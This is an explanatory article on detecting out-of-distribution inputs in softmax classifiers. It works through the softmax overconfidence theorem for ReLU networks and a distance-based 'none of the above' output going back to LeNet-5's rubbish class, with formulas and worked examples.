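# A "none of the above" output in softmax classifiers: detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance from learned class centres

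## Why an ordinary softmax classifier cannot say "none of these"

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and most of those end in the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities cover only the classes on the list, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to no listed class. A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still divides all its probability among the numerals 0 to 9, and sometimes gives nearly all of it to one of them.

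One remedy scores each class by the input's distance from a learned centre for that class, and adds a "none of the above" output whose probability grows when the input is far from every centre. Following one input through an ordinary classifier shows the problem this output has to solve.

### From an input to probabilities

An image enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Just before the output layer, the image has become a new list of numbers, the feature vector $z$. The output layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from these it computes one unnormalised score per class, the logit:

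$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j)}$$

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it also throws something away. Here are three sets of logits for a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Exponentials | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
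| 12, 11, 10 | 162,755, 59,874, 22,026 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.000335, 0.000123, 0.000045 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

Adding a number $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, a factor that cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. If a logit measures the evidence for a class, the second row has strong evidence for every class and the third has almost none, yet the output is the same. Softmax expresses only how much the network prefers one class to another. Training doesn't correct this, because the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) depends only on the ratios between the exponentials and so doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

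### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier can have two different reasons for doubt, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates with a digit classifier. One is ambiguity between known classes, or "aleatoric uncertainty", as with a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. The other is unfamiliarity, or "epistemic uncertainty", as with a picture of clothing when the training data contained nothing like it.

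One safeguard is to accept the top class only if its probability exceeds a threshold, say 0.8, and otherwise pass the input to a person. This should work for ambiguous digits. The training set contains similar strokes, some labelled 1 and some labelled 7, and a network lowers its loss on them by splitting the probability roughly in proportion to the labels. But no training example determines the split for a picture of clothing, so its logits are whatever the learned weights happen to produce.

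*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives a toy example of a classifier for cats and dogs. A photograph showing both animals gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, even though the features of both are present. A photograph of a cactus gets 0.15 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 on the higher probability would reject the photograph of the cat and dog but accept the cactus as one of the two animals.

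Their numbers are invented, but early measurements on a real digit classifier look similar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the top probability averaged 86% on digits that the network misread, 91% on random noise and 92% on characters from printed typefaces. A threshold of 90% would therefore reject the average misread digit but accept the average noise image. The comparison is rough because not all misread digits are ambiguous. Correctly read digits tended to score higher still, so Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline detector. Its value is misleading, but it is often useful for ranking inputs.

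### Confidence far from the training data

The 91% average on noise came from one small network, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a much more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks whose nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, including networks with the usual convolution, pooling and residual layers. For almost any input $x$, if all its numbers are multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, the probability of some one class tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem requires that no two classes respond identically to the input in any region of the input space, a condition that a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.

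This happens because such a network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. While the same units are passing and blocking, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many of these patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many convex pieces with flat sides. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex piece after leaving it, so after finitely many crossings the point stays in one last piece. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ depends on the direction of $x$. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a gap that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits,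 the probability of that class approaches 1. With slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 and no constants, the leading class has a probability of 0.72 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

This also shows why some easy repairs fail. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature" makes every slope gentler, but the same class still has the largest logit. Rejecting inputs whose highest probability is below a threshold doesn't help when that probability tends to 1. An extra "none" class may not catch unfamiliar inputs either if its logit comes from an ordinary output layer, because that logit also follows a straight line and ends up largest only in directions where its slope is greatest. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) makes this point against earlier methods that trained such a class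 on unfamiliar examples.

To measure how far an input must be scaled before a classifier becomes overconfident, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by growing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they also trained the networks to be unsure on noise, the median factor rose to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

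Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But when they projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images on each of the four ordinary networks.

The result has other limits too. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so by the argument of Rashid and colleagues the confidence can no longer rise all the way to 1. It can still be very high, since a gap of 10 between the top two logits gives a confidence of about 99.995%. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate results of this kind, which concern ReLU networks in particular. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), however, extends the problem to several other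 uncertainty measures and to groups of ReLU networks that vote together.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks behave differently. In this older design, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from the training points. Far from all of those points, every logit is close to zero, so each of $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Putting distance into the logits can therefore prevent the overconfidence. But the probabilities still don't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that could equally well belong to any of the classes, because both get about $1/K$ for each class.

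### How researchers measure detection

Experiments on realistic images need a definition of "unfamiliar". In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for about forty detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call a distribution out-of-distribution (OOD) if nearly all its probability falls where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier, but the paper doesn't count a blurry picture of a dog as OOD, because "dog" is still the right answer.

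Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count the other objects in CIFAR-100 as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. The division is partly a convention. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, they sorted the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), counts pictures of clothing as near to handwritten digits because the backgrounds look alike.

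Two measures recur in this literature, and both start from an uncertainty score, such as 1 minus the top probability.

- AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the OOD input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.
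- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the classifier accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Suppose the threshold lets through 95 of 100 familiar inputs and also 7 of 20 OOD inputs. The FPR95 is 35%, and lower is better.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. On the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, softmax confidence separated house numbers from familiar photographs with a respectable AUROC of 0.85, but the FPR95 was 78%. FPR95 figures from different papers are also not always comparable, because the definition varies. Hein and colleagues and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) define it as above, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones.

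### Why softmax confidence still detects many OOD images

Despite the far-away theorem, softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs considerably better than guessing. Pearce and colleagues found AUROCs between 75% and 99% in the literature up to 2021, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to two properties of trained networks.

One is the arrangement of the output layer, whose weight vectors end up with similar lengths and almost even spacing, at angles of about 120 degrees for three classes. Familiar inputs cluster along these vectors, leaving wide zones of low confidence in between where an OOD input can fall. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the weight vectors of a small network in various positions and trained the rest of the network on three classes of digits. Every arrangement reached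 about 99.5% accuracy on digits, but only the even arrangement and the freely trained one gave a high AUROC for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing.

The other habit is filtering, in which the deeper layers of a network respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes. An OOD image mostly lacks those features or has them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Leaving aside the constants $b_k$, shortening the feature vector shrinks every logit by the same factor. This changes the softmax probabilities, although adding the same number to every logit would not. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.98; at a quarter of the length they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability falls to 0.60. Pearce and colleagues also fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier. The patterns with the highest confidence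 were noisy, but they all contained something resembling a digit.

One reply to Hein and colleagues is that scaling up an input is an odd way to make it unfamiliar. A digit in brighter ink is arguably still a digit, and images, text and audio all have bounded ranges.

that fair for ordinary photographs and weaker for noise, since the projected noise images stayed inside the legal pixel range and still drew confidence above 95%.

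Pearce and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. They tested unrelated datasets that were not chosen to deceive the network, and their training sets had little ambiguity. When many training inputs are ambiguous, low confidence is a less reliable sign of unfamiliarity. They cite an experiment in which Mukhoti and colleagues mixed deliberately ambiguous digits into the training set. Softmax confidence then detected clothing with an AUROC of 84%, against about 94% in Pearce and colleagues' own test with ordinary digits. Near-OOD inputs are also harder to detect. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for near and 85% for far OOD, and the best alternative way of scoring the same network raised the far figure to 96% but the near one only to 78%.

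Softmax may not be the main reason that softmax confidence fails. Pearce and colleagues trained a standard image network on each of five small-image datasets in turn and used the other four as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. An uncertainty score from the softmax probabilities averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. When they bypassed softmax and scored each input by the density of training data around its feature vector, the average rose to 92.6%. They attribute those 4.2 points to softmax, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect 100% to OOD and familiar inputs sharing the same region of feature space, which is called feature collapse. The 7.4 may be too high, because it includes any error caused by flaws in the density estimate. The split also varied greatly between datasets. Softmax accounted for 9.7 points and feature collapse for 1.5 on clothing images, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

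The distance to a learned centre depends only on the feature vector, so like any such score, it cannot undo feature collapse. Pre-training on a large and varied dataset reduced the problem. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to tasks such as satellite images, pets and flowers, the density score came close to 100% and softmax confidence to 99.5%, but telling satellite images from pets is an easy test because they are so different.

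## How distances and a constant produce the extra probability

The distance-based "none of the above" output goes back to LeNet-5, a network for recognising handwritten characters that LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. It became the core of a commercial cheque reader. Such a system usually has to cut a line of handwriting into separate characters before classifying them, and some cuts land in the wrong place. The right half of a badly cut 4 can look much like a 1, so a useful classifier has to reject fragments that aren't characters.

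### The "rubbish" class in LeNet-5

LeNet-5 turns a character image into a feature vector $z$ of 84 numbers. Its output layer then differs from the ordinary one. It holds a centre $\mu_k$ for each class and computes the squared Euclidean distance from the feature vector to each centre:

$$d_k = \|z-\mu_k\|^2 = \sum_j (z_j-\mu_{kj})^2$$

The network assigns the input to the class with the smallest distance $d_k$. LeCun and colleagues describe $d_k$ as a penalty for a poor fit between the input and the network's model of class $k$.

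Each centre is a hand-chosen drawing of its character on a grid of 7 by 12 pixels, with +1 for ink and −1 for background, so it has 84 coordinates. A pixel that differs between two drawings adds $2^2 = 4$ to the squared distance between their centres, so two characters that differ in ten pixels have a squared distance of 40. Easily confused characters, such as a capital O and a zero, have nearby centres, and a later stage that uses linguistic context can choose between them.

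LeCun and colleagues also chose distance units to help reject untypical patterns. Such a unit responds strongly only "within a well-circumscribed region" of the feature space, and untypical patterns are more likely to fall outside it.

The simplest loss for this network is the distance to the correct centre. LeCun and colleagues also gave a second loss, which compares the correct class with the alternatives, and they included a background "rubbish" class among these. For a training example of class $y$, the loss is

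$$d_y + \log\Big(e^{-\lambda} + \sum_k e^{-d_k}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This is the negative logarithm of a probability:

$$\frac{e^{-d_y}}{e^{-\lambda} + \sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

Without the term $e^{-\lambda}$, this would be an ordinary softmax with the negated distances as logits. The extra term gives the rubbish class a share of the total probability. LeNet-5 output only distances, and the rubbish class appeared only in the loss. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, later wrote the rubbish class as an additional output of the network.

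### The slot formula and its log-odds

That additional output is the slot, and its probability is

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{e^{-\lambda} + \sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

Each class contributes $e^{-d_k}$ to the denominator. This term equals 1 when the feature vector lies on the class centre, and it falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1, to 0.018 at 4 and to 0.000045 at 10. The slot has no centre or weights, so its term, $e^{-\lambda}$, is the same for every input. Its probability, $p_0$, grows only when the other terms shrink, and it approaches 1 as the feature vector moves away from all the centres.

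The "none of the above" probability $p_0$ is never zero, even when the feature vector lies exactly on a class centre. In that case, if the other centres are far away, $p_0$ is $e^{-\lambda}/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, or 1.8% for $\lambda = 4$.

The formula becomes simpler if one looks at the odds of the slot against all the classes together. Both $p_0$ and $1-p_0$ have the same denominator, which cancels:

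$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = m - \lambda, \qquad m = -\log\sum_k e^{-d_k}$$

The quantity $m$ is the soft minimum distance. The nearest centre dominates the sum, so $m$ is usually close to the smallest distance. For example, distances of 1, 9 and 12 give $m \approx 0.9996$. When several centres are about equally near, $m$ is lower than any of their distances. Two centres at a distance of 1, with no others nearby, give $m \approx 1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$.

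The "none of the above" probability $p_0$ depends on how far the soft minimum of the distances to the class centres is above or below the constant $\lambda$. It is about 0.95 when the soft minimum is 3 above $\lambda$ and about 0.05 when it is 3 below.

The same number appears elsewhere under another name. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) scores an input by the "free energy" of an ordinary classifier's logits $\ell_k$:

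$$E = -T\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}$$

With $\ell_k = -d_k$ and a temperature $T$ of 1, the energy score equals $m$. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detection methods on plant diseases, explains that the score is appealing because it keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. The usual training loss doesn't constrain that size, but a loss with a slot does, because larger distances to every centre increase the slot's probability.

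The value of $\lambda$ does not affect how a trained network ranks its inputs. For any $\lambda$, $p_0$ increases with $m$, so the slot has the same AUROC as the soft minimum distance. Changing $\lambda$ after training only moves the point at which rejection begins, but changing it before training can alter the features and centres.

### Two rules for rejecting an input

There are two natural ways to turn $p_0$ into a decision, and they don't always agree.

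One way to use the slot is to treat it like any other output and reject the input when the slot has the highest probability. All outputs share a denominator, so the slot has a higher probability than class $k$ when $e^{-\lambda} > e^{-d_k}$, that is, when $d_k > \lambda$. The input is therefore rejected when its distance to the nearest class centre exceeds $\lambda$, a condition that Habib Zadeh and colleagues state for the LeNet-5 loss. Comparing that distance directly with $\lambda$ gives the same decision without computing the probabilities.

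The other rule rejects the input when $p_0$ exceeds one half, so that "none" is more probable than all the classes combined. By the log-odds formula, this happens when the soft minimum distance exceeds $\lambda$.

How far apart can the two be? Write $d_{\min}$ for the nearest distance and $K$ for the number of classes. The sum in $m$ contains the term $e^{-d_{\min}}$, and none of its $K$ terms is larger than that. So the sum lies between $e^{-d_{\min}}$ and $K e^{-d_{\min}}$, and therefore

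$$d_{\min} - \log K \;\le\; m \;\le\; d_{\min}$$

The largest possible difference is $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The highest-output rule rejects every input that the half rule rejects. It also rejects some inputs that the half rule accepts, when the nearest distance is only slightly above $\lambda$ and several other classes are almost as close.

If a classifier has a thousand classes and $\lambda = 50$, and an input lies at a distance of 55 from every centre, the slot gets a probability of 0.13 and each class gets 0.0009. The slot is the highest output by a factor of about 148, but the classes together hold 87% of the probability. Someone who takes the top output would therefore conclude that the input is unfamiliar, while someone who looks only at $p_0 = 0.13$ might conclude that it is probably familiar.

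Using a different threshold on $p_0$ only shifts the cutoff on $m$. Rejecting an input when $p_0$ exceeds $t$ is the same as rejecting it when $m$ exceeds $\lambda + \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. For $t = 0.05$, this cutoff is 2.9 below $\lambda$.

### An example with three centres

Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers. Class 1 has its centre at (0, 0), class 2 at (4, 0) and class 3 at (0, 4). Distances are squared and $\lambda = 4$, so the slot and a class have equal probability at an unsquared distance of 2 from the class's centre. Under the highest-output rule, the classifier accepts everything inside the three circles of radius 2 around the centres.

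| Feature vector | Distances to centres 1, 2, 3 | Class 1 without the slot | Class 1 with the slot | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25, 12.25, 16.25 | >0.999 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| (2, 0) | 4, 4, 20 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (2, −0.5) | 4.25, 4.25, 24.25 | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.391 |
| (2, −3) | 13, 13, 53 | 0.500 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| (−3, −3) | 18, 58, 58 | >0.999 | <0.0001 | >0.9999 |

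The point (0.5, 0) is an ordinary member of class 1, and adding the slot lowers its class 1 probability by about two percentage points. The point (−3, −3) lies far outside all three circles. Without the slot, softmax still gives class 1 a probability close to 1, because 18 is much smaller than 58. With the slot, the comparison also includes $\lambda = 4$, which is much smaller than 18, so the slot receives almost all of the probability.

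The three points in the middle of the table are equally far from centres 1 and 2, so ordinary softmax gives each of these classes a probability of about one half at all three points. The slot separates (2, 0), where the two circles touch, from (2, −3), well outside them. At (2, −0.5) the two rules disagree, because the slot's output of 0.39 is the highest but is below one half. Along the vertical line through these points, $p_0$ rises above one half about 0.83 away from (2, 0).

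Habib Zadeh and colleagues showed the same contrast in trained networks, using an invented dataset with three classes in a plane. They first trained a small network with a softmax output and rejected any point whose top probability was below 0.9. This rejected only points near the boundaries between classes, and the network still labelled large empty regions with confidence. When they gave the same kind of network a distance-based output with a threshold, it also rejected most of the empty space.

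Their distance-based network also rejected ambiguous points, and the formula shows why that can happen. In the three-centre example, the midpoint between classes 1 and 2 is exactly $\lambda$ from both centres. If the two centres were 6 apart instead of 4, the midpoint's squared distance from each would be 9, and $p_0$ there would be 0.987. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 might then count as unfamiliar, even if the training data contained many such strokes. Whether the slot distinguishes ambiguity from unfamiliarity depends on the spacing of the centres relative to $\lambda$ and on where the network places ambiguous examples. The ratio between the class probabilities still shows the ambiguity, since the slot reduces all of them by the same factor.

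### Why squared distances need the slot

One might expect that distances alone would solve the problem and that the slot is a refinement. With squared distances that isn't so, as expanding the square shows:

$$-\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = -\|z\|^2 + 2\mu_k\cdot z - \|\mu_k\|^2$$

The term $-\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves an ordinary linear output layer, $w_k\cdot z + b_k$, with $w_k = 2\mu_k$ and $b_k = -\|\mu_k\|^2$. In the three-centre example, the logits at (−3, −3) are −18, −58 and −58 when computed as negative squared distances, and 0, −40 and −40 when computed with the linear layer. Softmax gives the same probabilities for both.

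Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) pointed out this equivalence in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, which introduced a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples. Each centre is the average feature vector of its class's examples, and a softmax over negative squared distances to the centres gives the probabilities. On a test with five classes of photographs and five examples of each, the method reached 68.2% accuracy, against 60.6% for the best earlier result in their comparison. Snell and colleagues suggest that a linear output is enough because the layers below can learn all the necessary nonlinearity. Cancelling $\|z\|^2$ did no harm in their task because every input belonged to one of the known classes, and the term doesn't affect the choice among them. Without it, though, the probabilities no longer show whether an input is far from every centre.

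With the slot, the term survives. Multiplying the top and bottom of the slot formula by $e^{\|z\|^2}$ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\|z\|^2-\lambda}}{e^{\|z\|^2-\lambda} + \sum_k e^{2\mu_k\cdot z - \|\mu_k\|^2}}$$

So a distance-based classifier with a slot is equivalent to a linear classifier with one extra class whose logit is $\|z\|^2 - \lambda$. At (−3, −3) this logit is 18 − 4 = 14, while the logit for class 1 is 0 and the logits for the other two classes are both −40.

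Along any straight line away from the origin of the feature space, the class logits change in proportion to the distance, while the slot's logit grows with the square of the distance. Far enough out in any direction, the slot therefore has the largest logit. An extra class from an ordinary output layer does not do this in every direction, but some other methods build the same quadratic growth directly into such a class.

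This also changes what happens when one scales up an input to a ReLU network, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Once the input $\alpha x$ has reached its last linear piece, the feature vector is $\alpha s + a$ for some fixed vectors $s$ and $a$. If $s$ isn't zero, every squared distance grows like $\alpha^2\|s\|^2$ and $p_0$ tends to 1, whereas in an ordinary softmax the probability of some class would tend to 1. If $s$ is zero, the feature vector and $p_0$ stop changing. An input is therefore guaranteed a high $p_0$ only if the network maps it to features far from every centre.

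Although $\|z\|^2 - \lambda$ grows with the length of the feature vector $z$, the class logits also depend on $z$, and the extra probability depends on $z$ only through its distances to the centres. A long feature vector is therefore not necessarily unfamiliar, nor a short one familiar. In fact, Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. A feature vector of zero lies at a squared distance of $\|\mu_k\|^2$ from centre $k$. In LeNet-5 that distance is 84 for every class, since each centre consists of 84 numbers that are +1 or −1. In the three-centre example, however, class 1 has its centre at the origin, so an input with no recognisable features would be assigned to class 1 with a probability of 0.98. Centres should therefore be kept away from the origin if unfamiliar inputs drift toward it.

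Because of this cancellation, the "centres" need not be at the centre of any group of inputs when there is no slot. If we add a third number to the feature vectors in the example, set it to 0 for every input, and move all three centres to a height of 100 above the plane, every squared distance rises by 10,000 but the ordinary softmax probabilities don't change. With the slot and $\lambda = 4$, the same move would push $p_0$ to practically 1 for every training example, and the loss would be enormous.

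*Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) also notes that the usual loss cannot guarantee that each class's logits form a cluster. It therefore fixes the centres in advance and adds a loss that pulls the training examples into tight clusters around them. In a small experiment with unsquared distances, *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) found that the network tended to learn "pivot points", which were nearer to their own class than to the others but not in the middle of it.

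### What changes if the distance is not squared

Some classifiers use the plain distance $\|z-\mu_k\|$ as the negative logit. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a loss, IsoMax, as a direct replacement for the usual softmax layer and loss. The plain distance contains a square root, so the expansion above no longer applies and the classifier isn't linear.

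It does have a different limitation. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any point to two centres can differ by no more than the distance between those centres:

$$\big|\,\|z-\mu_j\| - \|z-\mu_k\|\,\big| \le \|\mu_j-\mu_k\|$$

The gaps between the logits are therefore bounded, so softmax without a slot can't become arbitrarily confident. But far from the data, the probabilities don't approach an even split. For a unit vector $u$ and a large $r$, the distance from the point $ru$ to a centre $\mu_k$ is approximately $r - u\cdot\mu_k$. The $r$ is common to all classes and cancels, so the probabilities settle at a softmax over $u\cdot\mu_k$, which depends only on the direction.

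In the three-centre example, plain distances without a "none of the above" slot give class 1 a probability of 0.965 at its own centre. As the input moves diagonally away from the other two centres, this probability falls to 0.936 at (−3, −3) and levels off at 0.894, where it remains even a million units away.

Padhy and colleagues plotted this pattern for a small network with ten classes in a plane. Softmax over plain distances produced regions of uniform confidence that stretched to infinity, separated by the class boundaries. They wrote that softmax "undoes the distance constraint".

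With a slot, the common $r$ affects the probabilities, and $p_0$ again tends to 1 in every direction. It rises more slowly because the log-odds grow in proportion to $r$ rather than $r^2$. To keep the same three circles in the example, $\lambda$ must be 2 instead of 4. The slot then gets a probability of 0.90 at (−3, −3), compared with more than 0.9999 under squared distances, and 0.12 even at the centre of class 1. Multiplying the distances and $\lambda$ by the same factor greater than 1 sharpens the transition.

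Experiments on images suggest that plain distances help with detection but can make the probabilities less accurate. Padhy and colleagues report that softmax over plain distances detected OOD inputs better than the ordinary softmax layer but was systematically underconfident on familiar images, most visibly on CIFAR-10. Macêdo and colleagues aimed for outputs as evenly spread as possible rather than accurate probabilities, and used that spread (the entropy) as the uncertainty score. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, later replaced the entropy with the distance to the nearest centre. Together with a change to how the distances were computed, this improved detection significantly. The improvement fits the argument above, since entropy depends only on the normalised probabilities, while the nearest distance still contains the part that softmax removes.

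The probabilities of the known classes can also add up to less than 1 without an extra slot. Padhy and colleagues gave each class its own yes-or-no probability, equal to $2/(1+e^{\|z-\mu_k\|})$, which is 1 at the class centre and falls toward 0 with distance. An input with a low probability for every class is taken to belong to none of them. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method matched confidence to accuracy better than the others they compared. It did poorly as an OOD detector by AUROC, because misclassified familiar images got scores similar to those of OOD images. They also found the method hard to train from scratch on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet.

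Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, set the probability of a class directly to $e^{-\beta\|z-\mu_k\|}$, with fixed centres at equal distances from one another. The remaining probability goes to "none". There is no $\lambda$, and $\beta$ alone controls how quickly confidence falls with distance. However, the class probabilities can sum to more than 1. At a class's centre, that class has a probability of 1, and every other class adds a little. With a thousand classes and centres far enough apart that each adds only 0.000045, the total is 1.045. Herta and Voigt choose $\beta$ and the spacing so that the excess is negligible. On handwritten digits, their network matched softmax, at 98.8% accuracy. When some ImageNet classes were left out of training, most images from those classes got low confidence.

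Habib Zadeh and colleagues proposed another output layer, in which the slot's probability is a product of one factor per class and the outputs again don't add up to 1. It also has a constant $\lambda$, but the slot becomes the highest output when the distance to the nearest class centre exceeds roughly $\lambda/2$ (2.07 for $\lambda = 4$). A value of $\lambda$ from one formula therefore can't be reused in another.

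### Feature vectors of fixed length

Many networks rescale each feature vector to a length of 1 before comparing it with the centres, which also have a length of 1. The squared distance then depends only on the angle $\theta_k$ between the two:

$$d_k = 2 - 2\cos\theta_k$$

The squared distance between the feature vector and a class centre, both of unit length, is 0 when they point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The "none of the above" output is higher than the output for class $k$ when $\cos\theta_k < 1-\lambda/2$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and that class's centre. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the highest output if the feature vector makes an angle of more than 60 degrees with every centre.

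The slot's logit, $\|z\|^2-\lambda$, no longer grows quadratically, because $\|z\|^2$ equals 1 for every input and the logit is therefore constant. Making the original feature vector a hundred times longer does not change $p_0$. If unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones mainly in the length of their feature vectors, as in the shortening that Pearce and colleagues observed, an angle test can't detect them.

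Because no distance can exceed 4, $p_0$ can be small even when the slot has the highest output. With a thousand classes, $\lambda = 1$ and a feature vector at right angles to every centre, each class contributes $e^{-2}$ to the softmax denominator, and $p_0$ is only 0.003. Even if every centre could lie in the opposite direction from the feature vector, $p_0$ would stay below 0.02, so the half rule would never reject anything. Multiplying the distances and $\lambda$ by 20 raises $p_0$ for the perpendicular vector to 0.999998 without changing the 60-degree limit.

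Macêdo and Ludermir's revised loss includes such a factor. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) defines their distance as the plain distance between the two unit vectors, multiplied by a learned scale. It also proposes increasing each class's distance by the average distance to all the centres, to put more information about unfamiliarity into the logits. That average is the same for every class, so it cancels in an ordinary softmax just as $\|z\|^2$ does. It can affect only a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, such as the energy, the nearest distance or the probability of a "none of the above" output.

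## What the slot's probability means

Reading $p_0$ as the chance that an input belongs to none of the classes requires an assumption about where inputs come from. It is not enough that $p_0$ lies between 0 and 1, because every softmax output does, including the 0.85 that the cat-and-dog classifier gave to a cactus. A fairly simple assumption reproduces the slot formula exactly.

### One Gaussian per class and a flat background

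Suppose that a share $q$ of all inputs comes from outside the known classes and that the rest fall equally often into the $K$ classes. The feature vectors of class $k$ form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around the centre $\mu_k$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ independent features. All other inputs spread evenly over some region of feature space, where their density $u$ is 1 divided by the region's volume. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input with feature vector $z$ came from outside:

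$$P(\text{none}\mid z)=\frac{q\,u}{q\,u+\frac{1-q}{K}(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}\sum_k e^{-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by the factor in front of the sum turns this into the slot formula, with

$$d_k=\frac{\|z-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \lambda=\log\frac{1-q}{q}+\log\frac1u-\log K-\frac D2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The distance is now the squared distance to a class centre divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the clusters. The earlier examples used the plain squared distance, which corresponds to $\sigma^2=1/2$. If some classes are more common than others, each term in the sum needs a weight. Morteza and Li (2021) make this point for the same model of familiar data in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*.

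So $\lambda$ combines the share of outliers, the density of the background and the width of the clusters. The slot's output $p_0$ is a true probability only if $\lambda$ reflects the correct values of all three, the clusters are Gaussian and the background is uniform. In the earlier example with three centres in a plane, $\lambda=4$ is correct if outliers spread over a square with sides of 20 and make up 44% of all inputs. If they make up only 1%, the correct value is 8.3, and the slot's probability at the point (2, −0.5) falls from 0.39 to 0.008.

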